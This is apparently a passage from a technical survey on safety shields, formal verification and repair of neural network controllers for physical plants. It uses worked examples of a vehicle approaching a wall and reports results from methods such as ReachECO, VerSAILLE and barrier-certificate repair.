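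The number of histories grows quickly with $k$, so Cano and colleagues impose the limits in order. They first remove the histories that are losing because of position or speed, then check acceleration only for those that remain, and so on. On a grid with about 57,000 positions, this reduced the computation from 48 to 19 seconds. In another test, where the lower limits ruled out almost nothing, it took slightly longer than solving everything at once. In simulations, shields with more limits kept the vehicle away from high speeds and sharp turns, but it took longer to finish.

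### Shielding during training or afterwards

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds of shield, one that gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from and one that checks the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) shows how to build the second kind from the first by picking one action from the list, preferably the learner's own choice if it is there. Either kind can operate during training or only after training, and the timing greatly affects performance.

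Brorholt and colleagues tested this on five simulated plants, including the car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. They trained some controllers with the shield active from the start and others without it. They tested some of the controllers trained without a shield unprotected and added a shield to the rest after training. They repeated each training ten times and evaluated each resulting controller on 1,000 runs.

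Controllers trained with the shield performed better than those that received it afterwards. For the car, training with the shield gave a cost of 6,912, 39 percent lower than adding it later with random replacements. All the replacement rules in the table gave much higher costs. A controller trained without the shield may build its strategy around a manoeuvre that the shield forbids. When the shield interrupts that manoeuvre, the controller is left in a situation that its strategy handles badly. A controller trained with the shield learns what works best within the restrictions.

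Shielded controllers still lose some performance. Unshielded controllers with small penalties for accidents had the lowest costs, but they violated the safety specification. Brorholt and colleagues tried penalties of up to 1,000 per violation, and higher penalties made the controllers safer but did not guarantee safety.

These shields are not strictly sound, because Brorholt and colleagues found the transitions by simulating several points per cell. In one test, where a player has to keep a ball bouncing, a shield built with two sample points per dimension let the ball come to rest. With four or more, they found no violation in a million episodes under a controller that chose its actions at random. This gives 99 percent confidence that the probability of a safe episode is at least 99.9999 percent. A rigorous over-approximation would give a guarantee instead of an estimate, but computing it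 for the ball took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for sampling.

When a shield overwrites an action during training, the designer also has to decide what the learning algorithm records. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish several options. The algorithm can record the network's own action with the reward for the action the plant carried out, and it can subtract a penalty for the intervention. It can also record the action the plant carried out. This action matches the reward, but because it did not come from the network, it causes problems for algorithms that learn only from their current policy's choices. The replacement rule affects exploration too. Projection tries the actions at the edge of the allowable set disproportionately often, while random replacement spreads the trials over the whole set.

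In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all the shielded systems stayed safe. Replacing each unsafe action with a safe one, chosen without regard to its distance from the original, did best on average across five learning algorithms, ahead of projection and masking. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved training. Both tasks are small stabilisation problems, so the ranking may not carry over to other plants.

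A network trained with a shield may come to depend on it. In cell 3 at speed 2, a masked network always brakes, whatever its scores, so training does not teach it to score "brake" above "hold". If an engineer later removes the shield, the network may hold its speed and crash. The simplest solution is to keep the shield as a permanent part of the controller. Penalizing interventions can also teach the network to propose allowable actions itself. But even if the shield never intervenes during a long test, the network may still choose an unsafe action in a cell the test did not visit.

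### Obstacles that appear during operation

An ordinary shield is computed for one safety specification. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers new obstacles as it moves, and each discovery changes the set of safe states. Corsi and colleagues compute a "dynamic shield" for this situation.

The robot in Corsi and colleagues' work sees a square area around itself. On their coarsest grid, this area has $20 \times 20 = 400$ position cells, each of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles would mean solving $2^{400}$ safety games, so the researchers solve only 400 in advance, one for each cell that could be blocked. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program takes the shields for those cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.

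This intersection can leave a state with no actions. Suppose a robot that cannot stop is in a corridor. It can enter a side room, where it can circle forever, or continue to a fork. At the fork it has to go left or right, and each branch also leads to a space where it can circle.

| Allowable actions | In the corridor | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Left branch blocked | turn off, continue | right |
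| Right branch blocked | turn off, continue | left |
| Intersection | turn off, continue | none |
| After removing dead ends | turn off | none |

Continuing to the fork is safe if only one branch is blocked. When both are blocked, the intersection still includes that action, even though the robot would have nowhere to go from the fork. The program therefore runs the deletion algorithm again on the remaining actions. The algorithm deletes the fork because no allowable action is left there, then rules out "continue" in the corridor because that action leads to the fork.

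Starting from the intersection of the individual shields gives the same maximally permissive controller as a fresh computation. Any controller that avoids all the obstacles also avoids each one separately, so every individual shield allows its actions, and so does their intersection. This starting point saves time because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions, which leaves fewer transitions to process and often fewer passes.

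Preparation, including building the finite model, took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Corsi and colleagues then tested 70 random navigation tasks on each grid. On average, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Recomputing it from scratch took up to five times as long, with the largest difference on the finest grid.

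### Switching safely to a new shield

Having a correct shield for each map does not guarantee safety when the map changes, because an action that is safe on the current map may take the robot to a place where every action is unsafe on the next map.

Corsi and colleagues surround the visible area with an artificial fence, so the shield treats everything beyond it as an obstacle. The robot may then take only actions that leave it able to stay inside the visible area forever. Drivers follow a similar rule at night when they go slowly enough to stop within the range of their headlights.

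The fence alone does not guarantee that each new shield has an allowable action. For example, the robot may need the whole visible area to drive in a circle. When it moves one cell to the right, the visible area moves with it. If an obstacle appears at the new right-hand edge, no circle fits in the new area, so the new shield has no allowable action. But the robot can still complete the old circle, because every cell on it was free when the robot saw it.

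The program therefore keeps using the old shield until the robot reaches a state where the new one allows an action. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has an allowed action if it starts with a working shield and all obstacles are stationary. The guarantee would no longer hold if a person walked into the old circle.

In simulation, their robot sometimes stayed safe but made no progress, like the vehicle that stays 1.3 metres from the wall because its network keeps outputting "accelerate". This can happen because a shield blocks bad plans without supplying better ones.

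### Delays

A prepared table is quick to consult, but an online update may take too long. The robot in Corsi and colleagues' model chooses a new action every tenth of a second, so a two-second update lasts 20 control steps. In principle, the old shield can stay in use during the update because it remains valid as long as the obstacles don't move. Because the robot moves in the meantime, the program would then have to check that the new shield allows at least one action in the robot's current state. Corsi and colleagues' safety proof assumes that each update finishes within its control step.

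Slow sensors and actuators cause a different problem. Suppose the vehicle is in cell 5 at speed 2, and each action takes effect one step after the shield approves it. The vehicle is about to carry out a "hold" approved one step earlier. The table for cell 5 allows another "hold", but by the time it takes effect, the vehicle will be in cell 2 or 3, where only "brake" is allowed.

The shield should instead look up every cell that the vehicle may occupy when the action takes effect, and permit only the actions allowed in all of them. In this case "brake" remains. In other plants, the cells may have no allowed action in common, as at the fork with two blocked branches. A designer can avoid such dead ends by including the pending action in each state of the finite model and running the deletion algorithm on the larger model. Cano and colleagues point to existing shields that add memory in a similar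 way to handle delayed observations.

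## Checking a trained network against the allowable actions, and repairing it

A shield has to run beside the network for as long as the plant operates. An engineer can leave the shield out if a check before deployment proves that it would never intervene. This check uses the same table of allowable actions as the shield, but it also needs the network's weights because it has to cover every state in a cell, not just the states that come up in operation.

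### The condition for each cell

In a winning cell $q$, the network $N$ passes if

$$N(x) \in \hat A(q) \quad \text{for every } x \in X_q.$$

If every winning cell passes, a plant that starts in one of them stays safe forever. The network takes only actions that a shield would have allowed, so the soundness argument for the finite model applies unchanged.

A program tests this condition by computing an over-approximation $\bar N(q)$, a set that contains every output the network can produce in the cell, and checking whether $\bar N(q) \subseteq \hat A(q)$. If the labels are action boxes, the outputs may fall in several boxes as long as all those boxes are allowable. If the network scores each action and takes the one with the highest score, as many do, the program has to show that no forbidden action can have the highest score anywhere in the cell.

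The test treats each cell separately, so the work can run in parallel, but an engineer has to repeat it whenever the weights change.

### Bounding the network's outputs

The fastest method is interval propagation, which applies interval arithmetic to the network layer by layer. It takes little more time than running the network twice, but it ignores how the units in a layer depend on each other. For example, take the network $\max\{x,0\} - \max\{x-1,0\}$ on a cell where $x$ lies between 0 and 2. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so interval propagation puts the output between $-1$ and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the second unit always equals the amount by which the first exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't.

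Linear relaxation preserves part of this connection. Suppose a ReLU has input $t$ between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. Its output $y$ then satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge t, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three lines enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. In the example, the first unit is always on, so its output is $x$. The second unit's input is $x-1$, which lies between $-1$ and 1, so its output is at most $x/2$. The network's output is therefore at least $x/2$ and at most the smaller of $x$ and 1, which gives the exact range from 0 to 1. In larger networks, some error usually remains. The widely used CROWN algorithm keeps only one upper and one lower line per unit and substitutes them backwards from output to input, which avoids solving a linear program.

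An exact solver removes the remaining error by adding a variable $b$ to each uncertain unit, with the value 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use the constraints

$$y \ge t, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le t - l(1-b), \qquad y \le u\,b.$$

The constraints force $y=t$ when $b=1$ and $y=0$ when $b=0$. Minimising and maximising the network's output under these constraints gives its true limits. Each of these problems is a mixed-integer linear program, and in the worst case the solver has to try every on-off pattern of the uncertain units. Units that are always on or always off throughout the cell don't need a variable $b$. Tighter bounds $l$ and $u$ identify more of these units, so verification tools usually run interval propagation or CROWN first.

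### Checking two controllers for the vehicle

Suppose a network in the wall example computes a score $z$ from the distance $d$ and the speed $v$. The vehicle brakes if $z$ is below 0, holds its speed if $z$ is at least 0 but below 4, and accelerates if $z$ is 4 or more. If the chosen action is unavailable, the vehicle holds its speed.

The first controller uses $z = d - 3v$. This score is linear, so interval propagation is exact. In cell $k$ at speed $v$, it ranges from $k - 3v$ up to, but not including, $k + 1 - 3v$. The thresholds fall on cell boundaries, so the controller takes a single action throughout each cell. In the winning cells, it chooses:

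| Speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | cells 0 to 3 | cells 4 to 11 |
| 1 | cells 0 to 2 | cells 3 to 6 | cells 7 to 11 |
| 2 | cells 2 to 5 | cells 6 to 9 | cells 10 and 11 |
| 3 | cells 5 to 8 | cells 9 to 11 | none |

In the finite model, a new speed of 1 is allowable from cell 2 onwards, a new speed of 2 from cell 5 and a new speed of 3 from cell 9. Every entry respects these limits. For instance, at speed 2 the vehicle accelerates only from cell 10 onwards. All 41 winning cells pass, so this controller needs no shield.

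The second controller uses $z = d - 2v$ and reacts later. At speed 2 it already holds from cell 4 and accelerates from cell 8, and at speed 3 it holds from cell 6. Five winning cells fail:

| Failing cell | Action | New speed | Allowable in the model from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at speed 2 | hold | 2 | cell 5 |
| 8 at speed 2 | accelerate | 3 | cell 9 |
| 6, 7 and 8 at speed 3 | hold | 3 | cell 9 |

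On the plant itself, a new speed of 2 is safe at 4 metres or more, and a new speed of 3 is safe at 7.5 metres or more. The controller's only real mistake is therefore holding speed 3 at distances from 6 to below 7.5 metres. If it does this at 7 metres and the vehicle slips half a metre in every step, the distance falls to 3.5 metres. Even under full braking, the distance then falls to 1 metre, and the vehicle hits the wall in the next step.

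### What a failed cell can mean

Cell 6 at speed 3 is a real fault because the action is dangerous at every distance in the cell. Cell 4 at speed 2 and cell 8 at both speeds are false alarms caused by the finite model's coarse cells. Cell 7 at speed 3 contains both dangerous and harmless states.

With a deeper network, a cell can also fail because the bound on the outputs is too loose. In the example with two ReLUs, interval propagation gives a lower bound of $-1$, so the cell would fail if negative actions were forbidden, even though the network never produces one. A tighter bounding method solves this, as does splitting the cell into smaller boxes and bounding the outputs on each, as with reachable sets.

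When the check fails, an exact solver returns a specific state where the network takes a forbidden action, so a loose bound can't be the cause of the failure. The engineer can then simulate the plant from that state. A crash in the simulation confirms the fault, but a run without a crash is only weak evidence against it.

A real fault may still be harmless if the plant never reaches the failing cell. Repeating the deletion algorithm on a model that contains only the network's actions can account for this. For $z = d - 2v$, the algorithm deletes the five failing cells, then the cells from which the controller may enter them, and so on. Only 17 of the 41 winning cells remain, and a vehicle at rest is certified safe only if it starts in the first seven metres.

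This result is far too cautious. A vehicle that starts at rest must take steps at speeds 1, 2 and 3 before it can hold speed 3, which move it at least 6 metres forward. It starts less than 12 metres from the wall, so it is less than 6 metres away when it first reaches speed 3, and the controller brakes there.

### Following the loop from its starting states

Forward reachability analysis automates this kind of argument. It starts with a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. For the vehicle under $z = d - 2v$, starting at rest at any distance, all reachable states lie within these ranges:

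| Speed | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to below 12 |
| 1 | 0 to below 11 |
| 2 | 1.5 to below 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 to below 6 |

From any state in these ranges, the controller's next action keeps the vehicle within them, whatever the slip. At speed 3, for example, the controller always brakes, which slows the vehicle to speed 2 at a distance of between 2 and 4 metres. No state in the ranges is a collision, so a vehicle that starts at rest never collides, whatever its starting distance.

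The proof works because the ranges can end inside a cell. If the analysis rounded each range outwards to whole cells, it would find a path from rest in cell 11 through cells 10, 8, 4 and 1 to a collision. At speed 3, cell 4 includes a distance of 4.0 metres, but the vehicle is never closer than 4.5 metres at that speed.

The controller here takes one action per cell, so evaluating the network once gives the action for a whole cell, without bounding its output over a range of inputs. Some researchers train networks to act this way, and Kresse and colleagues describe two examples. Trainify trains a network and checks it in a loop, splitting cells until the controller meets its specification. BBReach fixes the cells before training and afterwards propagates boxes of states through the plant.

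Predicate abstraction groups states by yes-or-no conditions that an engineer chooses, such as "the distance is below 4 metres". All states with the same answers form one abstract state. For each pair of abstract states, a solver decides whether the network's action can take the plant from a state in the first to a state in the second. The resulting model leaves out every action that this network never takes. Like a model built on a grid, it can still contain false collisions.

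For ordinary ReLU networks and nonlinear plants, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues encode the plant and the network in one optimisation problem. They bound each nonlinear function of the plant above and below by piecewise-linear functions, which form a polyhedral enclosure. A solver then minimises and maximises each state variable at the next step, and these bounds form a box that contains all the next states. Repeating this one step at a time loses precision. The method can instead encode several steps in one larger problem, which is more accurate but takes longer to solve.

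Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, shorten this calculation by working from both ends. They follow the loop forwards from the initial states for most of the steps. For the last few steps, they start from the unsafe set and compute backwards which states could lead into it under the network's actions. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last of them does not overlap the backward sets, the loop is safe for the whole period. For the largest network on each of three benchmarks, the times were:

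| Benchmark | Steps | Forward only | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, a cart | 20 | 3.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle, a simple car | 50 | 2,928 s | 409 s |
| Attitude, a rotating aircraft | 10 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s |

The backward part doesn't help on the easy benchmark and saves the most time on the car benchmark. The forward-only run also determines whether the system reaches its goal, while FABRIC needs a separate calculation for that. On the aircraft benchmark, that calculation takes 10,659 seconds, so proving both properties takes about twice as long with FABRIC as with the forward-only run.

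These proofs cover a limited number of steps from a limited set of starting states. The example in the 2025 work on polyhedral enclosures is a version of the car benchmark in which the car starts within a square only 0.05 units wide. The cell-by-cell check covers every winning cell for any number of steps, but it needs a finite model of the whole state space.

### Checking against a proved formula

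A mathematical proof about the plant can also provide a guarantee without a time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that checks a network against such a proof. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions a controller may take in each state. Someone must prove in differential dynamic logic that every controller that follows the rule stays safe forever. This logic can express programs that interact with differential equations, and a theorem prover checks the proof.

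The proof provides two formulas. The invariant $I(x)$ describes the states in which the guarantee holds, like the set of winning cells. The formula $C(x,u)$ describes the permitted actions, like the table of allowable actions. A solver then looks for a state that satisfies

$$I(x) \ \text{ and not } \ C(x, N(x)).$$

If it proves that there is none, the network follows the envelope wherever the invariant holds, and the loop is safe forever.

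The wall example is simple enough for this approach. The plant's exact limits fit a single formula, which allows a new speed $v'$ if

$$d \ge \tfrac{1}{2}v'^2 + v'.$$

The invariant contains the states in which braking meets the condition. The search finds no violation for $z = d - 3v$. For $z = d - 2v$, it finds violations at speed 3 and exactly the distances from 6 to below 7.5 metres, with no false alarms from coarse cells.

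The formula contains a square, but fast network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to handle this. It replaces the nonlinear terms with piecewise-linear bounds, divides the problem into parts that a standard verifier can process, and collects every region where the verifier finds a violation. A ReLU network is affine within each of these regions, so another solver can test the original formula there with only the state variables as unknowns, and discard any violation that the linear bounds introduced.

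They applied it to networks that tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, for example by climbing faster. Each network has 270 ReLUs. The check covered all inputs for which the other aircraft stays level, but left out the advisory that there is no conflict. Of the eight networks, one for each previous advisory, two were safe. Proving this took about 20 minutes per network, and one of the two proofs succeeded only because Mosaic removed false violations. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their faults took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the network told the pilot to climb and then reversed the advice, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

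A formula needs no grid, so its size does not grow with the precision, and it can describe curved boundaries exactly. However, someone has to find an envelope and an invariant and prove them correct. The deletion algorithm finds the winning cells and their actions automatically, but it raises more false alarms. An envelope can also be stricter than necessary, so a network that violates it may still be safe.

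### Finding the step to repair

After a failed check, an engineer could replace the network's action in every failing cell with an allowable one. This effectively stores a shield inside the controller. For $z = d - 2v$, it would change the action in five cells, although the controller needs no repair if the vehicle starts at rest. Retraining could introduce new faults in other cells.

Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, which repairs the controller only in states the loop can reach from its starting states. It applies to controllers that take one action per cell, called a policy cell. ReachECO tracks the reachable states forwards as a collection of boxes until an action could lead to an unsafe state. It then searches backwards for the latest step at which another action would still have helped.

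Suppose the vehicle under $z = d - 2v$ starts 9.9 metres from the wall at speed 2. Forward analysis gives:

| Step | Speed | Distance | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9.9 | accelerate |
| 1 | 3 | 6.4 to 6.9 | hold |
| 2 | 3 | 2.9 to 3.9 | brake |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 to 1.9 | brake |

After step 3, the vehicle may hit the wall. ReachECO first checks whether another action at step 3 avoids this, but the controller already brakes there and the other actions are worse. It then moves back to step 2 and looks for two safe actions in a row, but braking there does not rule out a collision either. At step 1, it looks for three. If the vehicle brakes at step 1, it is then 3.9 to 4.9 metres from the wall at speed 2, and braking twice more stops it in time. ReachECO therefore changes "hold" to "brake" in cell 6 at speed 3 and repeats the forward analysis from step 1. It leaves the other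 four failing cells unchanged.

The search also records regions where no action can prevent a crash. It adds a box to this losing set only if every repair action takes the whole box into states already known to be losing. Later searches can then stop as soon as they reach the set, without tracing the same crash again.

### Reconciling several repairs

A policy cell may appear in several failures, but the controller can take only one action in it. Fixing one failure may require the car to steer left in a cell, while fixing another, which passes through a different part of the same cell, requires it to steer right. ReachECO therefore stores all the safe alternatives that the search found for each failure, including what the controller has to do afterwards, before it chooses any repairs. A constraint solver then looks for one action per policy cell such that the actions together resolve every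 failure, and prefers actions close to the original ones.

If no such choice exists, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs one step earlier and searches again. A repair that starts at step 0 cannot move earlier. If such repairs conflict with each other, or if no safe alternative exists even at step 0, the program returns "unknown". The over-approximation may have caused the conflict, so this result does not prove that the plant cannot be controlled safely.

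Kresse and colleagues apply ReachECO to networks whose training produces digital circuits. These circuits consist mainly of lookup tables, each with six input bits and 64 stored bits. The first layer compares each measurement with fixed thresholds, so its output bits already identify the current policy cell. The repair attaches a small circuit that recognises the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. In every other cell, the correction is zero, so the output doesn't change.

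### What ReachECO guarantees

A repaired controller is guaranteed to be safe only from the initial states that the analysis covered, whereas a table can cover all winning cells. The guarantee holds for the number of steps checked, or forever if the reachable boxes stop spreading. It assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the plant can reach, both at the control steps and between them. The plant equations that Kresse and colleagues use have no disturbance term, so accounting for gusts or slip would require larger boxes.

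ReachECO always terminates if there are finitely many policy cells, repair actions and steps, and if the constraint solver always finds a solution when one exists. This is mainly because each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed, and there are only finitely many ways to assign actions to the cells. Retraining on counterexamples is not guaranteed to terminate.

The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO finds a repair if one exists, where a repair is a choice of one action per policy cell that passes the same over-approximated check for the full number of steps, including the requirement to avoid the final losing set. The theorem also requires the search to try every available action, which Kresse and colleagues acknowledge usually takes too much computation. A weaker version requires the search to try only the actions of one such safe controller. If the search tries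 only full braking but the car can stay safe only by steering, the theorem doesn't guarantee that ReachECO will find a repair.

### Results on three control tasks

The first test is adaptive cruise control (ACC), in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The model allows very strong braking, so a car closing in at 20 metres per second needs only 2 metres to match the other car's speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12 to 33 percent of test runs. After repair, none crashed, and ReachECO proved that all five would stay safe indefinitely. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

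Knowing the losing set makes a large difference to the running time. With starting distances of up to 30 metres, the repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO did not learn any losing states. Learning them during the search reduced this to 29 seconds, and supplying the exact losing set reduced it to 3 seconds. For distances of up to 100 metres, Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with several forms of retraining:

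| Method | Safety information supplied | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | exact losing set | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| BBReach and retraining | exact losing set | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Teuber and colleagues' verifier and retraining | exact losing set | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | unsafe set | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
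| Retraining with a distance-based reward | unsafe set | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

The third and fifth rows use ordinary ReLU networks, so their times are not directly comparable with the others. The fourth row also depends on a hint from the designer. Without the exact losing set, the search had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which was not feasible with all 11 repair actions. Full braking is an obvious choice for a car that must not hit the car ahead, but other plants may have no single action that is always the best repair.

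In the second task, Docking2D, a spacecraft approaches a docking point and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. No entry in a 2025 verification competition could certify the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues used a larger set and followed the loop for more than 850 steps, until every box had reached the dock. They certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in 5 policy cells, although it had shown no failures in 1,000 test runs. The third had been safe in only about 76 percent of test runs from these starting states and needed changes in 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

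This task also shows how much the forward analysis reduces the size of the patch. Kresse and colleagues estimated the size of a patch that corrects every policy cell from which one step could break the speed limit, whether or not the spacecraft ever reaches that cell. For the third controller, that patch would need at least 120,000 additional lookup tables, compared with about 6,400 for ReachECO's.

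In the third task, Car2D, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 test runs, but forward analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO made small changes to 39 policy cells in 42 seconds, after which the analysis proved the controller safe. Test runs almost never entered some of these cells, which may have contained rare faults that the tests missed. Alternatively, the analysis may have been too cautious.

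All three plants have between two and four state variables. Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the main unsolved problem, because both the forward analysis and the backward search require more computation.

### Repairing a safety certificate after an obstacle appears

ReachECO repairs a controller for a fixed set of unsafe states. If a new obstacle appears after deployment, even a correct proof no longer covers the plant's surroundings. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, update the proof only near the obstacle and change the controller there only if necessary.

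Their proof is a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the state that satisfies three conditions for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state},\\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state},\\
B(x') &\le \lambda B(x) && \text{for every step from a safe state } x \text{ to } x'.
\end{aligned}$$

If $B$ is zero or negative now, the third condition keeps it zero or negative at the next step, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state. The states with $B(x) \le 0$ play the same role as the cells that survive the deletion algorithm for one fixed controller. Here a second neural network represents $B$, so there is no table of cells.

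When an obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues draw a box around it and look for a new certificate inside the box. They first keep all but the last layer of an earlier certificate and solve a linear program for the last layer's weights. If this fails, they also adjust the controller inside the box. If that fails, they retrain both the controller and the certificate there. They test the conditions at finitely many grid points, with safety margins based on Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. Finally, they compare the old and new certificates wherever the plant can cross the edge of the box, because two valid certificates do not guarantee safety if their values are incompatible.

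The method succeeded every time in tests on four small control tasks with five new obstacles each. Repairs for the first obstacle took between 50 and 932 seconds, while most later ones took between 11 and 86 seconds because the method could reuse a repaired certificate. The average reward fell by 16.2 percent after all five repairs. Global retraining succeeded in only three of the cases, and in those the local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average, with a range of about 3.5 to 26 times.

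In two of the tasks, shrinking the box to 60 percent of its default size made the repair fail, while enlarging it by 20 percent required changing the controller as well. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

On one task with three new obstacles, a shield that performs its safety checks online needed 573 seconds of computing over 200 runs, compared with 96 seconds for the repairs. The difference would be smaller with fewer runs, and it is little evidence of how a shield with a precomputed table would compare. The repair is most useful for obstacles that stay in place, such as a rockfall in a mine where vehicles drive the same route every day. While the repair is being computed, the plant needs another way to stay safe, such as stopping or keeping its distance.

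## Precision, computing cost and memory

One-metre cells cause false alarms when an engineer checks a controller for the vehicle, and they cause a shield to brake unnecessarily. Smaller cells help with both problems but make the finite model larger, and its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Several methods keep the model small, but most of them exclude some allowable actions.

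### Why a sound model forbids safe actions

All the states in a cell share one set of actions, so the most dangerous state decides for the rest. In the wall example, with cells of width $h$, let $T_v$ be the distance from which the model allows a new speed of $v$. In one step at that speed, the vehicle covers up to $v + 0.5$ metres, and it must then be able to brake to $v-1$. So

$$T_0 = 0, \qquad T_v = T_{v-1} + v + 0.5, \text{ rounded up to a multiple of } h.$$

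Without the rounding, the formula gives the plant's exact limits. Three grids give the following limits, in metres:

| New speed | 1 m cells | 0.5 m cells | 0.4 m cells | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 |

A grid of half-metre cells gives the exact answer but has 96 cells instead of 48 and 402 transitions instead of 201. The grid with 0.4-metre cells has 120 cells and is still less precise, because its cell edges fall in the wrong places. A finer grid is certain to be at least as precise only if it subdivides the old cells and the bounds on the reachable sets get no looser.

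Each rounding adds less than $h$, and these errors add up during braking, so the limit for speed $v$ is too high by less than $vh$. Plants that take many steps to get out of danger therefore need finer cells.

Loose bounds on the reachable sets cause a separate error. Suppose the program's bound is 10 centimetres too wide at each end whenever the vehicle moves. On the half-metre grid, the limits go back up to 2, 5 and 9 metres, which cancels the whole benefit of the finer grid. Even with tiny cells, the limits cannot fall below 1.6, 4.2 and 7.8 metres unless the bound improves. In that case it is better to compute tighter reachable sets than to add cells.

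### How fast the model grows

Suppose a plant has $n$ state variables with $N$ intervals each, and $m$ action components with $M$ values each. If a typical reachable box spans $s$ intervals in every direction, the number of transitions is about

$$N^n \cdot M^m \cdot s^n.$$

With $N = 50$, two action components of 10 values each and $s = 3$, this gives:

| State variables | Cells | Cell-action pairs | Transitions |
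|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 2.25 million |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 625 million | 51 billion |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 1.56 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion |

At four bytes per transition, the model with two variables takes 9 megabytes and the one with four takes about 200 gigabytes. Storing only two opposite corners of each reachable box removes the factor $s^n$. This reduces the model with four variables to about 5 gigabytes, but the one with six still needs more than 12 terabytes.

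Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$ for $n$ variables, or by 64 for six. The number of transitions can grow even faster, because a disturbance of fixed size covers more of the smaller cells. In the wall example, a moving vehicle has up to two possible next cells on the half-metre grid and up to three on a quarter-metre grid. The finer grid does not make the result more precise in this example.

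### Putting small cells only where they matter

A multi-scale model uses large cells in most of the state space and small ones near the limits. In the wall example, halving only two of the twelve distance cells, those from 1 to 2 metres and from 7 to 8 metres, gives the exact limits with 56 cells instead of 96.

These places aren't known in advance, so a refinement algorithm can start with a coarse grid, run the deletion algorithm, split the losing cells and repeat. For the vehicle, one round splits seven cells, and the resulting 55-cell model has exactly the right winning states. But its table of actions is still too strict. It allows the vehicle to accelerate to speed 3 only from 8 metres, because the algorithm didn't split the cell from 7 to 8 metres, which was already winning at speed 2. For a shield, the designer should also split winning cells in which the model forbids some actions.

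The savings are smaller in high dimensions. The boundary of an $n$-dimensional region has $n-1$ dimensions, so if each variable is divided into $N$ small intervals, covering the boundary takes on the order of $N^{n-1}$ cells. For six variables with 50 intervals each, that is still about 300 million cells.

### Computing only the transitions that are needed

A lazy program computes a transition only when the starting states or the algorithm require it, instead of building the whole model first. If the vehicle always starts at rest in cell 5, it can reach only 14 of the 48 cells, and the program can ignore the others. The guarantee then covers only the cells that the program explored. This approach saves little computation or memory if the plant can reach most of the state space.

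A lazy program can also stop checking a cell's actions once it has found a safe one. This is enough for a designer who needs only one safe controller, but it doesn't produce the full set of allowable actions that a shield or a training method would use.

If a plant is monotone, its safe actions can be found with less computation and no loss of precision. In the wall example, choosing a lower new speed or starting at a greater distance never increases the danger, so the whole table of actions reduces to four limits. Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026) use the same property in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* for a car that follows another. If their controller allows a certain engine torque, it also allows every lower one, so the program needs to find only the highest allowable torque in each cell.

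### Splitting the plant into overlapping parts

For a building with ten rooms, ten temperature intervals per room and one five-setting heater in each room, a single model has $10^{10}$ cells and almost ten million combinations of heater settings. If each room has its own model, which also includes the temperatures of the two neighbouring rooms, each model has 1,000 cells and five actions, and the ten models have 10,000 cells in total.

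In the method of Meyer and colleagues, each room's model assumes that every temperature it leaves out can take any value in its safe range. The controllers can rely on each other in this way without circular reasoning. If all the temperatures are in their safe ranges now, every controller's assumption holds, so each controller keeps its own room in range for the next step. The same argument applies at every later step. In each model, only the room's own temperature leaving its safe range counts as a failure, because the neighbouring rooms have their own controllers.

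The overlap between the models makes them more precise. Suppose the safe range is 18 to 22 degrees and a room's next temperature includes a tenth of its neighbour's current temperature. Leaving the neighbour out of the model adds an uncertainty of 0.4 degrees at every step. Including it with half-degree cells reduces this to 0.05 degrees. Meyer and colleagues found that overlapping models need much less computation than a single model and are less cautious than models that share no variables.

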